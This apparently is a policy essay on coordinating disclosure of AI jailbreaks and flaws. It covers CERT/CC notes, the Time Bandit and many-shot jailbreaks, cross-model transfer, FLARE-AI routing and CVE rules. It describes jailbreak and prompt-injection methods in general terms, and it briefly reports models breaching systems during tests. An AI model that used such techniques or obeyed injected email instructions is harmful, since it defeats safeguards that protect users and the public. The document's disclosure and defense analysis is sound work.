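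A better measurement would start with dated jailbreaks from public forums. Every month, researchers would rerun the exact prompts, along with some new rewordings, and count how many still worked on each model. The existing cases already show that publication does not reliably lead to a fix within weeks.

### How far they transfer

In *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, Schneier quotes the abstract of a study that tested harmful requests written in verse on 25 models. The researchers' selected poems often worked, and on some companies' models they worked more than 90% of the time. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services vulnerable to one jailbreak and seven vulnerable to another, with almost the same wording each time. According to CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, attackers can also develop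 jailbreaks on small models that anyone can download and then use them on the most advanced systems.

Other results show that defenses vary widely between models. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend for reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Someone who sees a public jailbreak work on one model therefore has good reason to try it on others, but shouldn't assume it will work.

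*Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for people who run disclosure programs, argues that universal jailbreaks in leading models are "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Its example is a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that the UK AI Security Institute's testers spent six hours developing. The bulletin raises concerns about the hundreds of millions of people who may use such a model through other companies' products. But OpenAI could protect most of those people by fixing its own safeguards, so the example doesn't fit the argument well.

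CERT/CC's list is better evidence for the bulletin's view, because a jailbreak that works on eight companies' services needs eight fixes, but the companies don't necessarily have to act together. When several vendors share a secret vulnerability, the first to announce a fix can alert attackers while the others are still exposed, so the vendors need to agree on a date. Once a jailbreak is public, a company that fixes it quickly doesn't put the others at greater risk.

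Fire and colleagues point out that nobody can patch a model that people have already saved on their own computers. A coordinator could only warn the companies that host such a model, and they can at least put filters around it.

### Whether the answers are available anyway

CERT/CC considered the two jailbreaks it listed low in severity on their own, but warned that a motivated attacker could use them to produce phishing emails and malware. Anthropic's tests of other models more strongly supported its claim about Fable 5.

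Developers could easily stretch this defense too far. If the only other source of a dangerous answer is a competitor's jailbroken model, each company can excuse its own jailbreak by pointing to the other, and neither has to fix anything. The fair comparison is with what people can get without jailbreaking any model. The result of that comparison may also change with each release, since a jailbreak that extracts only common knowledge from one model might extract something much more dangerous from its successor.

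Under the draft severity scale from Anthropic and its partners, a jailbreak is more serious if it is public, because more attackers can get the method. A jailbreak posted on Reddit is therefore more urgent than a private one that unlocks the same dangerous ability.

### Cases where coordination was tried

CERT/CC's first jailbreak note of 2025 covered Time Bandit, a method that exploited ChatGPT's confusion about periods of history. According to heise online's *ChatGPT*, Kuszmar found the method and contacted OpenAI, which referred the matter to Bugcrowd. SC Media reported that Kuszmar turned to CERT/CC's online platform for coordinating such reports after failing to reach OpenAI directly.

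CERT/CC notified OpenAI of the jailbreak on December 16, 2024. Forty-five days later, after OpenAI had mitigated the problem, CERT/CC published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025). CERT/CC had also reproduced the jailbreak several times. In its tests, ChatGPT removed the offending prompt with a message that it violated the rules, and then answered it anyway.

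CERT/CC reached OpenAI while the method was still private. Press coverage might have gotten the company's attention just as well, but attackers would have learned the method the same day OpenAI did. CERT/CC couldn't have prevented that for a jailbreak that was already on Reddit, but it could still have reproduced the jailbreak, which would give a developer more evidence than a stranger's post.

For the two jailbreaks that affected several services, CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on March 6, 2025, Meta on March 18 and X on April 8. It published its note on April 25, so the first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. Microsoft is not on the list of notified companies, although Copilot is among the affected services.

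CERT/CC reports in its note that various companies altered their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it doesn't name the companies or date the changes. The only company statement in the note is from DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability, and promised to keep improving its protections. The note lists DeepSeek among the services affected by the first jailbreak but also gives its status as "not affected". Without dates for the changes, outsiders can't tell whether the private notice prompted them or whether publication would have had the same effect.

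In 2024, Anthropic directly warned other developers about many-shot jailbreaking, which uses very long prompts full of examples, before publishing its research on the method. With 256 examples, the method succeeded about 75% of the time for deception and 40% for violent or hateful responses, according to Live Science's *'Jailbreaking' AI services like ChatGPT and Claude 3 Opus is much easier*. It worked on competitors' models as well as Anthropic's. In one set of Anthropic's tests, checking and modifying the prompt before the model read it reduced the success rate from 61% to 2%.

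Without advance notice, Anthropic's competitors would probably have learned of the paper about an attack on their products only when it was published. The notice gave them time to start on a defense before attackers could read the paper. The paper also described a remedy that Anthropic had tested, which competitors would be unlikely to find in a forum post.

Outsiders who want to warn several companies may need permission. Anthropic's program for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 lets researchers tell other affected companies and publish once they have agreed on the timing, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Transluce also reserves the right to warn other developers, and it generally publishes within 60 days. But if a participant in one of OpenAI's biology contests noticed that a prompt also worked on Gemini, they would have to get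 around a nondisclosure agreement to tell Google.

### Notifying, retesting and recording

Once a jailbreak is public, a coordinator's alert is less useful because it no longer gives developers a head start. Large developers may have already seen the jailbreak, and those that ignore researchers may ignore a coordinator too. An alert is still worth sending to smaller companies and to those that build on other companies' models, especially if it lists the affected products. The coordinator should send it immediately, without an embargo. A system like FLARE-AI could reduce the paperwork to one form if it starts delivering reports to most of the companies concerned.

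Retesting is still useful after a jailbreak becomes public, because the publicity doesn't show whether a fix works. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that the US government imposed its export controls when Anthropic did not immediately fix the Fable 5 jailbreak. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested both the original safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic says they found both extraordinarily strong.

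Few public jailbreaks will get that much attention, but a coordinator could rerun the important ones after each reported fix and each major release. It would need to reword them, since a developer might have blocked only the published prompt. Transluce sometimes withholds some of its attack prompts so that it can check later whether a developer has fixed the wider problem. Developers can run these tests themselves, probably at lower cost, but then their customers have to trust the developers' own results.

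*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* notes that jailbreaks don't get CVE numbers, so two companies could be working on the same one without realizing it. A public record would give them a common name for it and let triagers check whether a flaw is already public, one of the details that recipients told Longpre and colleagues they need.

Someone who receives a report similar to Time Bandit can look up the Time Bandit record and see that CERT/CC described the method publicly on January 30, 2025. CERT/CC reissued the record in July 2026 with a link to Kuszmar's article. But the machine-readable version lists no affected products and gives no results from newer models, so a developer can't use it to find out whether the jailbreak still works anywhere. CERT/CC could add the date and result of the latest test on each model without publishing a working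 prompt.

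## The danger of passing around working reproductions

A report to a developer usually has to include the working prompt, although a public record can leave it out. The developer's staff need the exact words, the settings and the model version to reproduce a flaw, and anyone else who gets those details can reproduce it too. Broad flaw reporting would send each report to more organizations, so more working attacks might also reach people who would misuse them.

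The objection mainly concerns jailbreaks, prompt injections and other flaws that someone could exploit on purpose. Reporters can safely give full details of many of the flaws that a wider scope would add, such as bias and bad advice. For example, a question about taking ibuprofen with warfarin can reveal a serious flaw, but an attacker gains nothing by learning how to ask it.

### What a jailbreak report can contain

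A jailbreak report can contain the bypass method, the harmful output and sometimes material that is illegal to possess, and each needs its own precautions.

The bypass method is the prompt or technique that defeats the safeguards. It is dangerous for as long as it works, so an embargo is a good way to handle it. Publishing it does little harm once every affected developer has blocked it.

Harmful output stays dangerous after a developer fixes the flaw that produced it. If a chatbot has written accurate instructions for making a weapon, they remain accurate when the prompt no longer works. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes how AI models are making parts of expert biological judgment, which once took years of training to acquire, cheap and widely available. A transcript saved from a new model may therefore be more dangerous than one from an older model.

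Some material, especially child sexual abuse material, is illegal to possess for any reason. Image and video generators can produce it, and Longpre and colleagues warn that merely possessing or submitting the evidence may be a crime. A reporter can't avoid that legal risk by choosing trustworthy recipients or waiting for a fix.

### The case against wide sharing

This objection is pieced together from points made mostly by people who weren't arguing against broad flaw reporting. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, keeps its attack prompts private. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) explain in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that disclosure is especially risky when an attack transfers between models or works on open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can patch centrally. Longpre and Appel support broad reporting but acknowledge that reporting a flaw before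 it is fixed is riskier when the flaw transfers between models. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of flaws could attract attackers.

The argument is that developers need dangerous details to verify a flaw, and that each recipient and central store adds another place those details can leak from. A leak could do lasting damage, because some developers would still be working on a fix and some open-weight models would never get one.

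### Whether verification needs every detail

A developer that has the prompt can generate the harmful output itself, so the reporter can omit it from the report. In October 2025, AI safety researcher Rich Barton-Cooper sent redacted screenshots when reporting a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The screenshots showed that the model had given guidance on building a chemical weapon, according to an essay by Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave in AI Frontiers. SpaceXAI sent only an automated reply, so nobody knows whether redacted evidence would have satisfied its staff.

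Sometimes the reporter can leave out the prompt too, because a session identifier may be enough for the developer to find the conversation in its own logs. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the identifier. But it helps only if the developer kept the conversation, and it doesn't help a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

Maple and colleagues would tell developers only in general terms how a model fails and which safety property is affected. They withhold the test prompts partly because developers might train their models to pass the test without making them safer in general. Withholding prompts makes sense for a benchmark that will also test later models, but it would be a poor rule for flaw reports, because a developer learns little from hearing that role-play sometimes gets past its safeguards.

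### More recipients, more chances of a leak

Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a report during the embargo, independently of the others. With *n* recipients, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 2% for two recipients, 11% for twelve and 26% for thirty. Zhu and colleagues think a flaw report may need to reach a dozen or more organizations, so the added risk could be considerable.

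The risk falls if only some recipients get the working prompt. Of twelve recipients, perhaps four are developers that need it to protect their models. If only those four receive it, the chance of a leak drops to about 4%. The agencies and databases can do most of their work with a description of the flaw. The objection that each added holder raises the risk of a leak is therefore strong against sending everyone the prompt, but much weaker against telling many organizations that a flaw exists.

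Leaving out an affected developer is also risky, since attackers may find the same jailbreak on their own. In this example, giving the prompt to a fifth developer raises the chance of a leak by about one percentage point, but it lets that developer fix a model that might otherwise stay vulnerable indefinitely.

Even if every developer gets the report on the same day, they may act or publish at different times. In late July 2026, the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. According to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026), Irregular considered this a single issue, but the companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. These were incidents rather than jailbreaks, but if a private jailbreak affected several companies, a coordinator could ask them all to delay publication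 until the slowest developer had a fix, up to a final deadline.

### What a leak adds to what attackers have

The harm from a leak depends partly on how hard the model was to jailbreak. A leaked method for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro would save an attacker little money, because both were cheap to jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the same tests, would be worth much more to an attacker, so a developer should restrict it more tightly.

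Attackers can also pick a model that hardly needs jailbreaking. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio tested 52 models and found that the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious model overall refused almost all of them.

Maple and colleagues measured how much known jailbreaks increase unsafe responses from eight open-weight models. The models gave unsafe responses to about 11% of plain requests and about 19% of the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. For the three smaller models, the average increase was about 21 percentage points. These figures are rough because the automated graders made more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable.

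A leaked jailbreak may therefore add little for someone content with an open-weight model, but the best closed models are usually more capable. US government evaluators judged DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model released in April 2026, to be about eight months behind the leading closed models at hacking, according to *Policy Pulse*. A jailbreak for a leading closed model could give an attacker abilities that open-weight models won't have for months.

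The objection is right that nobody can recall an open-weight model, so an embargo on a jailbreak for one has no natural end. The developer can still use the report when training its next model. The lack of an end date is no reason to publish the working prompt, especially if it also works on closed models.

### How FLARE-AI limits the spread

FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports by default, since reporters download their own reports and choose who receives them. For reports that FLARE-AI delivers itself, Longpre and colleagues describe access controls that give developers the full technical details but limit incident databases to public information. The system also encrypts what it sends and scans free text for personal information.

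These controls on delivery can't stop someone from emailing the downloaded file to a database, and that file contains everything the reporter entered, including the prompt. A hurried reporter might also accept the whole list of recipients that FLARE-AI pre-selects. For a dangerous jailbreak, it would be safer to pre-select only the affected developers and let the reporter add others.

Each recipient also keeps its own reports, so attackers still have collections to steal. A large developer's collection of unfixed jailbreaks could be more valuable than anything a small clearinghouse holds. Without a central store, nobody can easily see that several people have reported the same flaw. A central index of affected models, dates and general descriptions would make duplicate reports easier to spot without storing any prompts.

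Longpre and colleagues concede that people could abuse the delivery system if its access controls are poor. They also expect smaller developers to have more trouble than large ones adopting machine-readable reports, and they accept that others may dispute their categories of harm. The form also does not settle whether a reporter who handles illegal content could face prosecution. Longpre and colleagues believe that the benefits of better coordination outweigh these risks if the system has appropriate safeguards.

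### Child sexual abuse material

FLARE-AI rejects any report involving child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Of the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AIID gives guidance on such material, although Google's bounty program refers people to a separate form for illegal content.

Child-safety organizations pointed out that reporters may classify this material as a harm to children or a human rights problem rather than as sexual content, so the designers made the guidance appear for all of these categories. Developers also wanted reporters to confirm, just before submitting, that they had attached nothing illegal.

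The child-safety experts recommended splitting the report in two. The reporter would send the full evidence, including prompts and any images, to an authority such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, following its instructions. A second report, without the sensitive material, would go to FLARE-AI. Some experts wanted to remove free text from this second report, because a detailed description might count as distributing illegal content. That report would then contain little more than the model's name and the fact that someone had flagged a risk.

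FLARE-AI adopted the referral to the authorities but blocks the sanitized report along with the full one. This keeps illegal material out of the system, but the developer may hear nothing unless the authority passes on a warning. The developer couldn't reproduce the flaw from a sanitized report but would know to contact the authority.

Child-safety experts gave MLCommons similar advice about its benchmark, saying that each model's results on child sexual exploitation would help organizations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons withheld those results from its 2026 release because it couldn't yet give adequate margins of error, but it expects to publish them later. Those organizations could then learn how often each model fails without anyone having to circulate the material.

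### The developers' private channel

Developers already share some dangerous flaws privately. In March 2025 every member of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit supported by AI companies, signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement restricts the exchange to the six member firms, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. These are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

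Under the agreement, vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, and threats include information about who might attack a model and how. The agreement also covers capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all related to safety and security. For example, a company may use a shared jailbreak to improve its safeguards or test its models. The Forum also set up legal arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

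Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to its *Progress Update* of February 2026. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking that have both legitimate and harmful uses. This sharing qualifies Longpre and colleagues' finding of little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

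But the Forum gives no figures for how many flaws its members have shared or fixed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave asked for public information on how much companies use the channel, which the Forum could provide without revealing any prompts.

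The agreement leaves out DeepSeek, Mistral and SpaceXAI, and smaller companies that build products on members' models. SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply, so the agreement excludes a developer that could benefit from shared defenses. The other model was from Google, which is a member, so membership doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other leading AI companies, and is considering how to share with governments. For now, an outside researcher has to report a flaw to a member and hope it passes the report on.

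The agreement also excludes most of the flaws that broad reporting would cover, since biased answers and ordinary bad advice don't threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. The Forum defends its narrow scope by arguing that open-ended sharing can bury recipients in low-value information. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. Meserole runs one of those channels. His advice is still reasonable for jailbreaks that might help someone build a weapon, but it doesn't help a nurse who wants to report dangerous medical advice.

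Government testers can also report flaws privately. The UK AI Security Institute found over a dozen vulnerabilities in the biological safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI made fixes as a result, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Very few people needed to know the details. The institute also had access to model versions and internal monitoring that outside reporters don't get, so most of them couldn't work the same way.

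### Who needs what for a biology jailbreak

A wide reporting system can use these private channels if it gives each recipient only the details that recipient needs. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) favored this approach for analyses of AI risk, with general findings shared widely and sensitive details reserved for trusted technical bodies.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* of March 2025 applies the same idea to tests of what AI models can do in biology. It divides information into three tiers: public, shared among trusted networks, and private. Specific model vulnerabilities are private, so only people who need them to make a decision, such as the developer or national security officials, should see them. The brief allows wider sharing after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months.

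Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot answer many kinds of forbidden questions, including dangerous ones about biology. The same prompt works on another company's chatbot. The researcher could divide the information like this:

| Recipient | What it needs | What the researcher can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| First chatbot's developer | Prompt, settings, model version, session identifier and success rate | The answers |
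| Second chatbot's developer | Prompt, settings, and the version and success rate for its own model | The answers and the first developer's session identifier |
| Companies with products built on either model | Affected versions and any protective steps | Prompt and answers |
| Government biosecurity specialists | General subjects of the questions, and selected answers if they must judge the danger | Prompt, unless they will test the fix |
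| Coordinator | Affected companies, estimated severity and planned publication date | Answers, and the prompt unless it will reproduce the flaw |
| Flaw database | After the fix, the general type of jailbreak, affected versions and dates | Prompt and answers |
| The public | After the fix, which models were affected and how long the repair took | Prompt and answers |

Biosecurity specialists are the only people who might need the researcher to send them the chatbot's answers. A chatbot can be confident and wrong about biology, so an expert has to judge whether its answers would help an attacker. If the developer employs such experts, they can generate and assess the answers inside the company.

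The researcher may struggle to prove the original finding if the developer later denies it. Maple and colleagues recommend secure evidence stores and timestamped submissions, which would let an independent reviewer settle the dispute. Such a store would need strong protection, but it could hold evidence from only serious or disputed cases.

The researcher also needs permission to tell the second developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that nondisclosure agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs but leave researchers free to notify governments and other affected developers. Researchers could also describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The current confidential biology bounties don't clearly allow this.

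Twelve months might be a sensible delay before publishing the prompt, particularly if some developers are slow to block it, but it is too long to hide the fact that a jailbreak existed. Before a fix, attackers could use that fact to choose which model to target. Once the affected developers have blocked the prompt, disclosing that the jailbreak existed gives attackers little help and lets customers see how quickly each company responded.

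## Whether flaw programs weaken the handling of security vulnerabilities

A coordinator such as CERT/CC that receives reports of jailbreaks also handles vulnerabilities in ordinary software, and some security practitioners fear that the new reports will get in the way of the old ones. Their objection has four steps:

1. Vulnerability handling works because it deals with a narrow kind of problem: a breach of confidentiality, integrity or availability in a named product, with an owner, a severity score and usually a fix.
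2. Complaints about model behavior often lack some or all of these.
3. If both kinds of report share the same labels, scores and queues, a label tells staff less about what is wrong and who should act.
4. Security teams therefore take longer to respond to real vulnerabilities.

### Who holds this view

Much of this argument appears in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, which Rich Harang and Erick Galinkin helped write in September 2025. Before anyone gives a model a CVE number, NVIDIA would ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the number would help users of that model find and fix the problem. For jailbreaks, leaks of training data and bias, NVIDIA almost always answers no to both. Attackers can manipulate any model they can query freely, so a CVE about one model would give its users nothing to patch.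 NVIDIA writes that labeling such behavior a model vulnerability "dilutes the purpose of CVEs".

NVIDIA compares these attacks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a website's form. The database runs the commands as designed, and the website is at fault for passing them on. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model likewise applies its training as usual, and that the surrounding application should have caught the hostile request.

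The comparison is weaker than it looks because a program with a memory bug also does exactly what its code directs, yet it is still considered defective. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, so a model that complies with one has failed to do what its developer wanted. NVIDIA's question of whether a number would help anyone fix the problem is a better test. It also leads NVIDIA to make an exception for models that an attacker has corrupted during training, because users can identify the affected file and stop using it.

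NVIDIA opposes assigning CVE numbers to AI models but does not oppose reporting flaws in them, so a separate flaw catalog would address most of its objection. Neither NVIDIA nor the bounty platform staff who spoke to Longpre and colleagues claimed that flaw reports would slow the response to vulnerabilities, so that part of the argument is inferred.

Other security practitioners want to bring the two fields closer together. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares jailbreaking to exploiting software vulnerabilities and calls for a standard way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The security company Palo Alto Networks says in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* that it is working with the CVE Program to prepare the program for AI.

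### How the CVE Program treats AI

The CVE Program has found it hard to decide which AI problems should get CVE numbers. In December 2024 a member of its board urged it to define them before outside organizations did, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). A month later, the program's AI working group reported "surprisingly mixed results" from a survey on which cases should get a number, according to the CVE Program (2025).

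By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products, which covered prompt injection and bugs in how software loads model files. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group emphasized that most problems arise in applications rather than in the models, a view close to NVIDIA's.

The program doesn't exclude AI, however. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, govern the organizations that assign CVE numbers, many of which are software vendors. Four of the rules matter here:

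- Behavior with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability.
- An organization can't decide whether to assign a number solely because a product uses AI.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not count, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability.
- An organization that still can't decide after a reasonable effort should assign a number.

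A vendor usually decides first whether a vulnerability in its own products qualifies for a number. If the vulnerability is already public and the vendor refuses to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the program decides.

The rules for assigning CVE numbers are looser than the objection assumes. Organizations should assign numbers even if no fix exists or the product no longer receives fixes. A CVE record doesn't establish that a problem is urgent, as Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out at a forum described by the CVE Program (2026). The CVE category is narrow mainly because it requires a security impact and a named product.

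### Four cases at the boundary

An assistant that leaks data when it reads an email with injected instructions has a security vulnerability, because an attacker can exploit a weakness in a named product and the user loses confidential information. The leak is a security impact even though the vendor might argue that the attacker only got past an imperfect filter for hostile instructions. The vendor could prevent the leak with a permission prompt. NVIDIA would assign the CVE to the application, which is where that safeguard belongs. The email also exposes a flaw, because the definition of a flaw includes violations of security policies.

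A jailbreak that makes a model produce rude text isn't a security vulnerability, because it doesn't give anyone access to data or disable a service. It is a flaw if the developer forbids rude language, or if a reporter can persuade the developer that it has an unwritten policy against such language. The developer could accept the report and not act on it for months. AI Frontiers argues that developers should urgently fix any reported jailbreak, but that urgency would be hard to justify in this case.

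**A universal jailbreak for weapons information.** This is the hardest of the four cases. The model's data is safe and the service is still running, but the attacker has obtained something the product was supposed to withhold. The CVE Program's definition also covers conditions that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, and a developer could reasonably call a ban on weapons instructions a security policy.

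The rule on imperfect detection supports the opposite conclusion. Anthropic has called full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible", so its safeguards seem to count as inherently imperfect methods. But a jailbreak that works on almost every forbidden subject might show that a safeguard is fundamentally ineffective. Such a jailbreak probably wouldn't get a CVE number under current practice, but the rules don't settle the matter. If the developer decided that it was a vulnerability, the other organizations that assign CVE numbers should normally agree.

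The flaw definition clearly covers a jailbreak that yields weapons instructions. But the jailbreak might rank below a minor website bug in a security queue, because CVSS scores don't capture this kind of harm. Mixing flaw reports with vulnerability reports can therefore harm the handling of flaws as well as vulnerabilities.

Suppose a model recommends hiring men over equally qualified women. This is a flaw and may be illegal, but it isn't a security vulnerability because no attacker is exploiting it. If somebody had planted the bias by tampering with the training data, it might count as a vulnerability under NVIDIA's exception for corrupted models, even though the rejected applicants would notice no difference.

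Because the flaw definition can cover all four cases, it helps in deciding which reports to accept but not which to read first.

### Whether the word "flaw" keeps them apart

Supporters of broad reporting can reply that they introduced the word "flaw" to avoid broadening the meaning of "vulnerability". Cattell and colleagues proposed it as an additional term for problems such as bias. If everyone used the two words this way, a biased hiring tool would never appear in a list of vulnerabilities.

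FLARE-AI blurs this distinction. Longpre and colleagues define both a hazard and a vulnerability as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. The only difference they give is that safety engineers commonly use "hazard," while security professionals use "vulnerability" for software security threats. Their definition of a flaw also closely resembles part of the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. The main change is that it covers policies on safety and other undesirable effects as well as security.

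In practice, the form separates hazards from vulnerabilities by asking whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. It doesn't ask whether the flaw threatens the confidentiality, integrity or availability of anything. If nobody has come to harm yet, the four cases would probably come out like this:

| Case | Security definition | Flaw definition | Likely FLARE-AI report type |
|---|---|---|---|
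| Injected email leaks data | Vulnerability | Flaw | Vulnerability |
| Jailbreak yields rude text | Not a vulnerability | Flaw if a policy forbids it | Vulnerability or hazard |
| Universal jailbreak for weapons information | Probably not, but arguable | Flaw | Vulnerability |
| Biased hiring recommendation | Not a vulnerability unless someone planted the bias | Flaw | Hazard |

Two or three of the four would be filed as vulnerability reports, although only the email clearly meets the security definition. Longpre and colleagues could fix most of this misclassification by asking whether someone could use the flaw to see or change data without permission, or to disrupt a service. A separate question about other malicious uses would still identify the weapons jailbreak as dangerous.

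Using "flaw" as a separate term has not done much to keep the meaning of "vulnerability" narrow, either in FLARE-AI or outside it. CERT/CC called the Time Bandit jailbreak a "security bypass vulnerability" in early 2025, well before FLARE-AI's release. When OpenAI (2025) explained that jailbreaks and hallucinations don't get CVE numbers, it called them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Security researchers who tested FLARE-AI noticed that its instructions for reproducing a problem said "vulnerability" where the rest of the form said "flaw".

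### From FLARE-AI to CERT/CC

Loose labels matter more when reports enter a system for handling software vulnerabilities. FLARE-AI can send reports to VINCE, the platform where CERT/CC coordinates with vendors on such vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, specialists from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team will review each report, and will arrange disclosure with the affected companies only if the report warrants it.

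Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI response team and advised the FLARE-AI project, says the staff can issue CVE numbers and public vulnerability notes. McIlvenny thinks this would help reach companies that build on an affected model, since someone who reports a problem in one product rarely checks all the others. This is clearly useful for the injected email, because several companies might have built the same weakness into their assistants, and their customers need a common name for it.

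Human review makes it unlikely that a report of a chatbot being rude would be added to the CVE catalog. FLARE-AI also reserves its CVE-compatible fields for what Longpre and colleagues call traditional security vulnerabilities, including prompt injection, model theft and poisoned training data. NVIDIA would attribute some of these to the application or the supply chain instead of the model, but all of them can involve a security breach. The link to CERT/CC is therefore much less likely to put unsuitable entries in the catalog than to add to reviewers' workload.

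### How a shared queue causes delay

Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week and receives 40 about vulnerabilities. If 20 reports about other flaws also arrive each week and the team works in order of arrival, its backlog grows by ten reports a week. After ten weeks, a new vulnerability report waits two weeks while the team checks the 100 reports ahead of it.

If the team always checks vulnerabilities first, vulnerability reports wait no longer than before, and only flaw reports are delayed. But someone has to sort the reports. If sorting a report takes a tenth as long as checking it, the team could sort up to 60 flaw reports a week along with its 40 vulnerability reports and still check every vulnerability, though it would have no time to check any flaws. With more than 60 flaw reports a week, vulnerability reports would start to wait despite their priority.

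A form that sorts reports accurately would save the team most of this work, but one that labels most jailbreaks as vulnerabilities would put them at the front of the queue, where, according to the objection, they would cause trouble. FLARE-AI's ambiguous question could therefore cause delays even if it led to no mistaken entries in the CVE catalog.

Carelessly mixing reports of content problems with vulnerability reports can slow a security team, as the objection claims, but the example doesn't show that this happens in real programs. Microsoft, which already receives both through the same portal, could test this by comparing how quickly its staff answered serious vulnerability reports before and after they began accepting reports of content problems.

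### The strain on vulnerability systems in 2026

Software vulnerability systems had little capacity to spare in 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, used to try to analyze every CVE for its National Vulnerability Database, adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. CVE submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in April 2026 NIST announced that it would analyze only CVEs that met certain criteria. The others stay in the database under the heading "Not Scheduled", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*.

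Officials said in August, at security conferences covered by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), that CISA's vulnerability team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time. The code-hosting company GitHub had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers since January. Katie Noble, who sits on the CVE Program's board and leads product security response at Intel, doubted that the program could keep up. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA was more confident, saying it would "find a way to scale".

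At the CVE Program's forum in July, participants said their workloads had risen sharply and would be hard to sustain. Daniel Larson of CISA described findings in abandoned projects, where it is unclear who should assign a CVE number, and overloaded vendors that take too long to confirm reports. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security urged people not to panic, arguing that the program exists to name vulnerabilities, so a longer catalog can simply mean that more people are finding and recording them. This is a good reason not to judge danger by the number of CVEs, but it doesn't reduce the workload for reviewers.

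The strain on vulnerability handling comes mainly from AI tools that find bugs in ordinary software, not from complaints about how models behave. Rejecting every complaint about a biased chatbot would not reduce the work these tools create. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* creates a trial role for AI companies because their models may find vulnerabilities faster than existing processes can absorb. OpenAI and Anthropic have received temporary authority to assign CVE numbers to some of the bugs their models discover.

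Flaw reports would add little to the CVE catalog or to NIST's workload, because most would never get a CVE number. They could still burden the people who decide which ones do. A hundred open flaw reports would increase the caseload of CISA's team by roughly a quarter. CERT/CC is better able to handle them than CISA, provided its AI specialists take the behavioral reports and its software analysts continue their usual work. FLARE-AI could help by suggesting CERT/CC as a recipient only when a reporter describes a security impact or a dangerous flaw that affects several companies.

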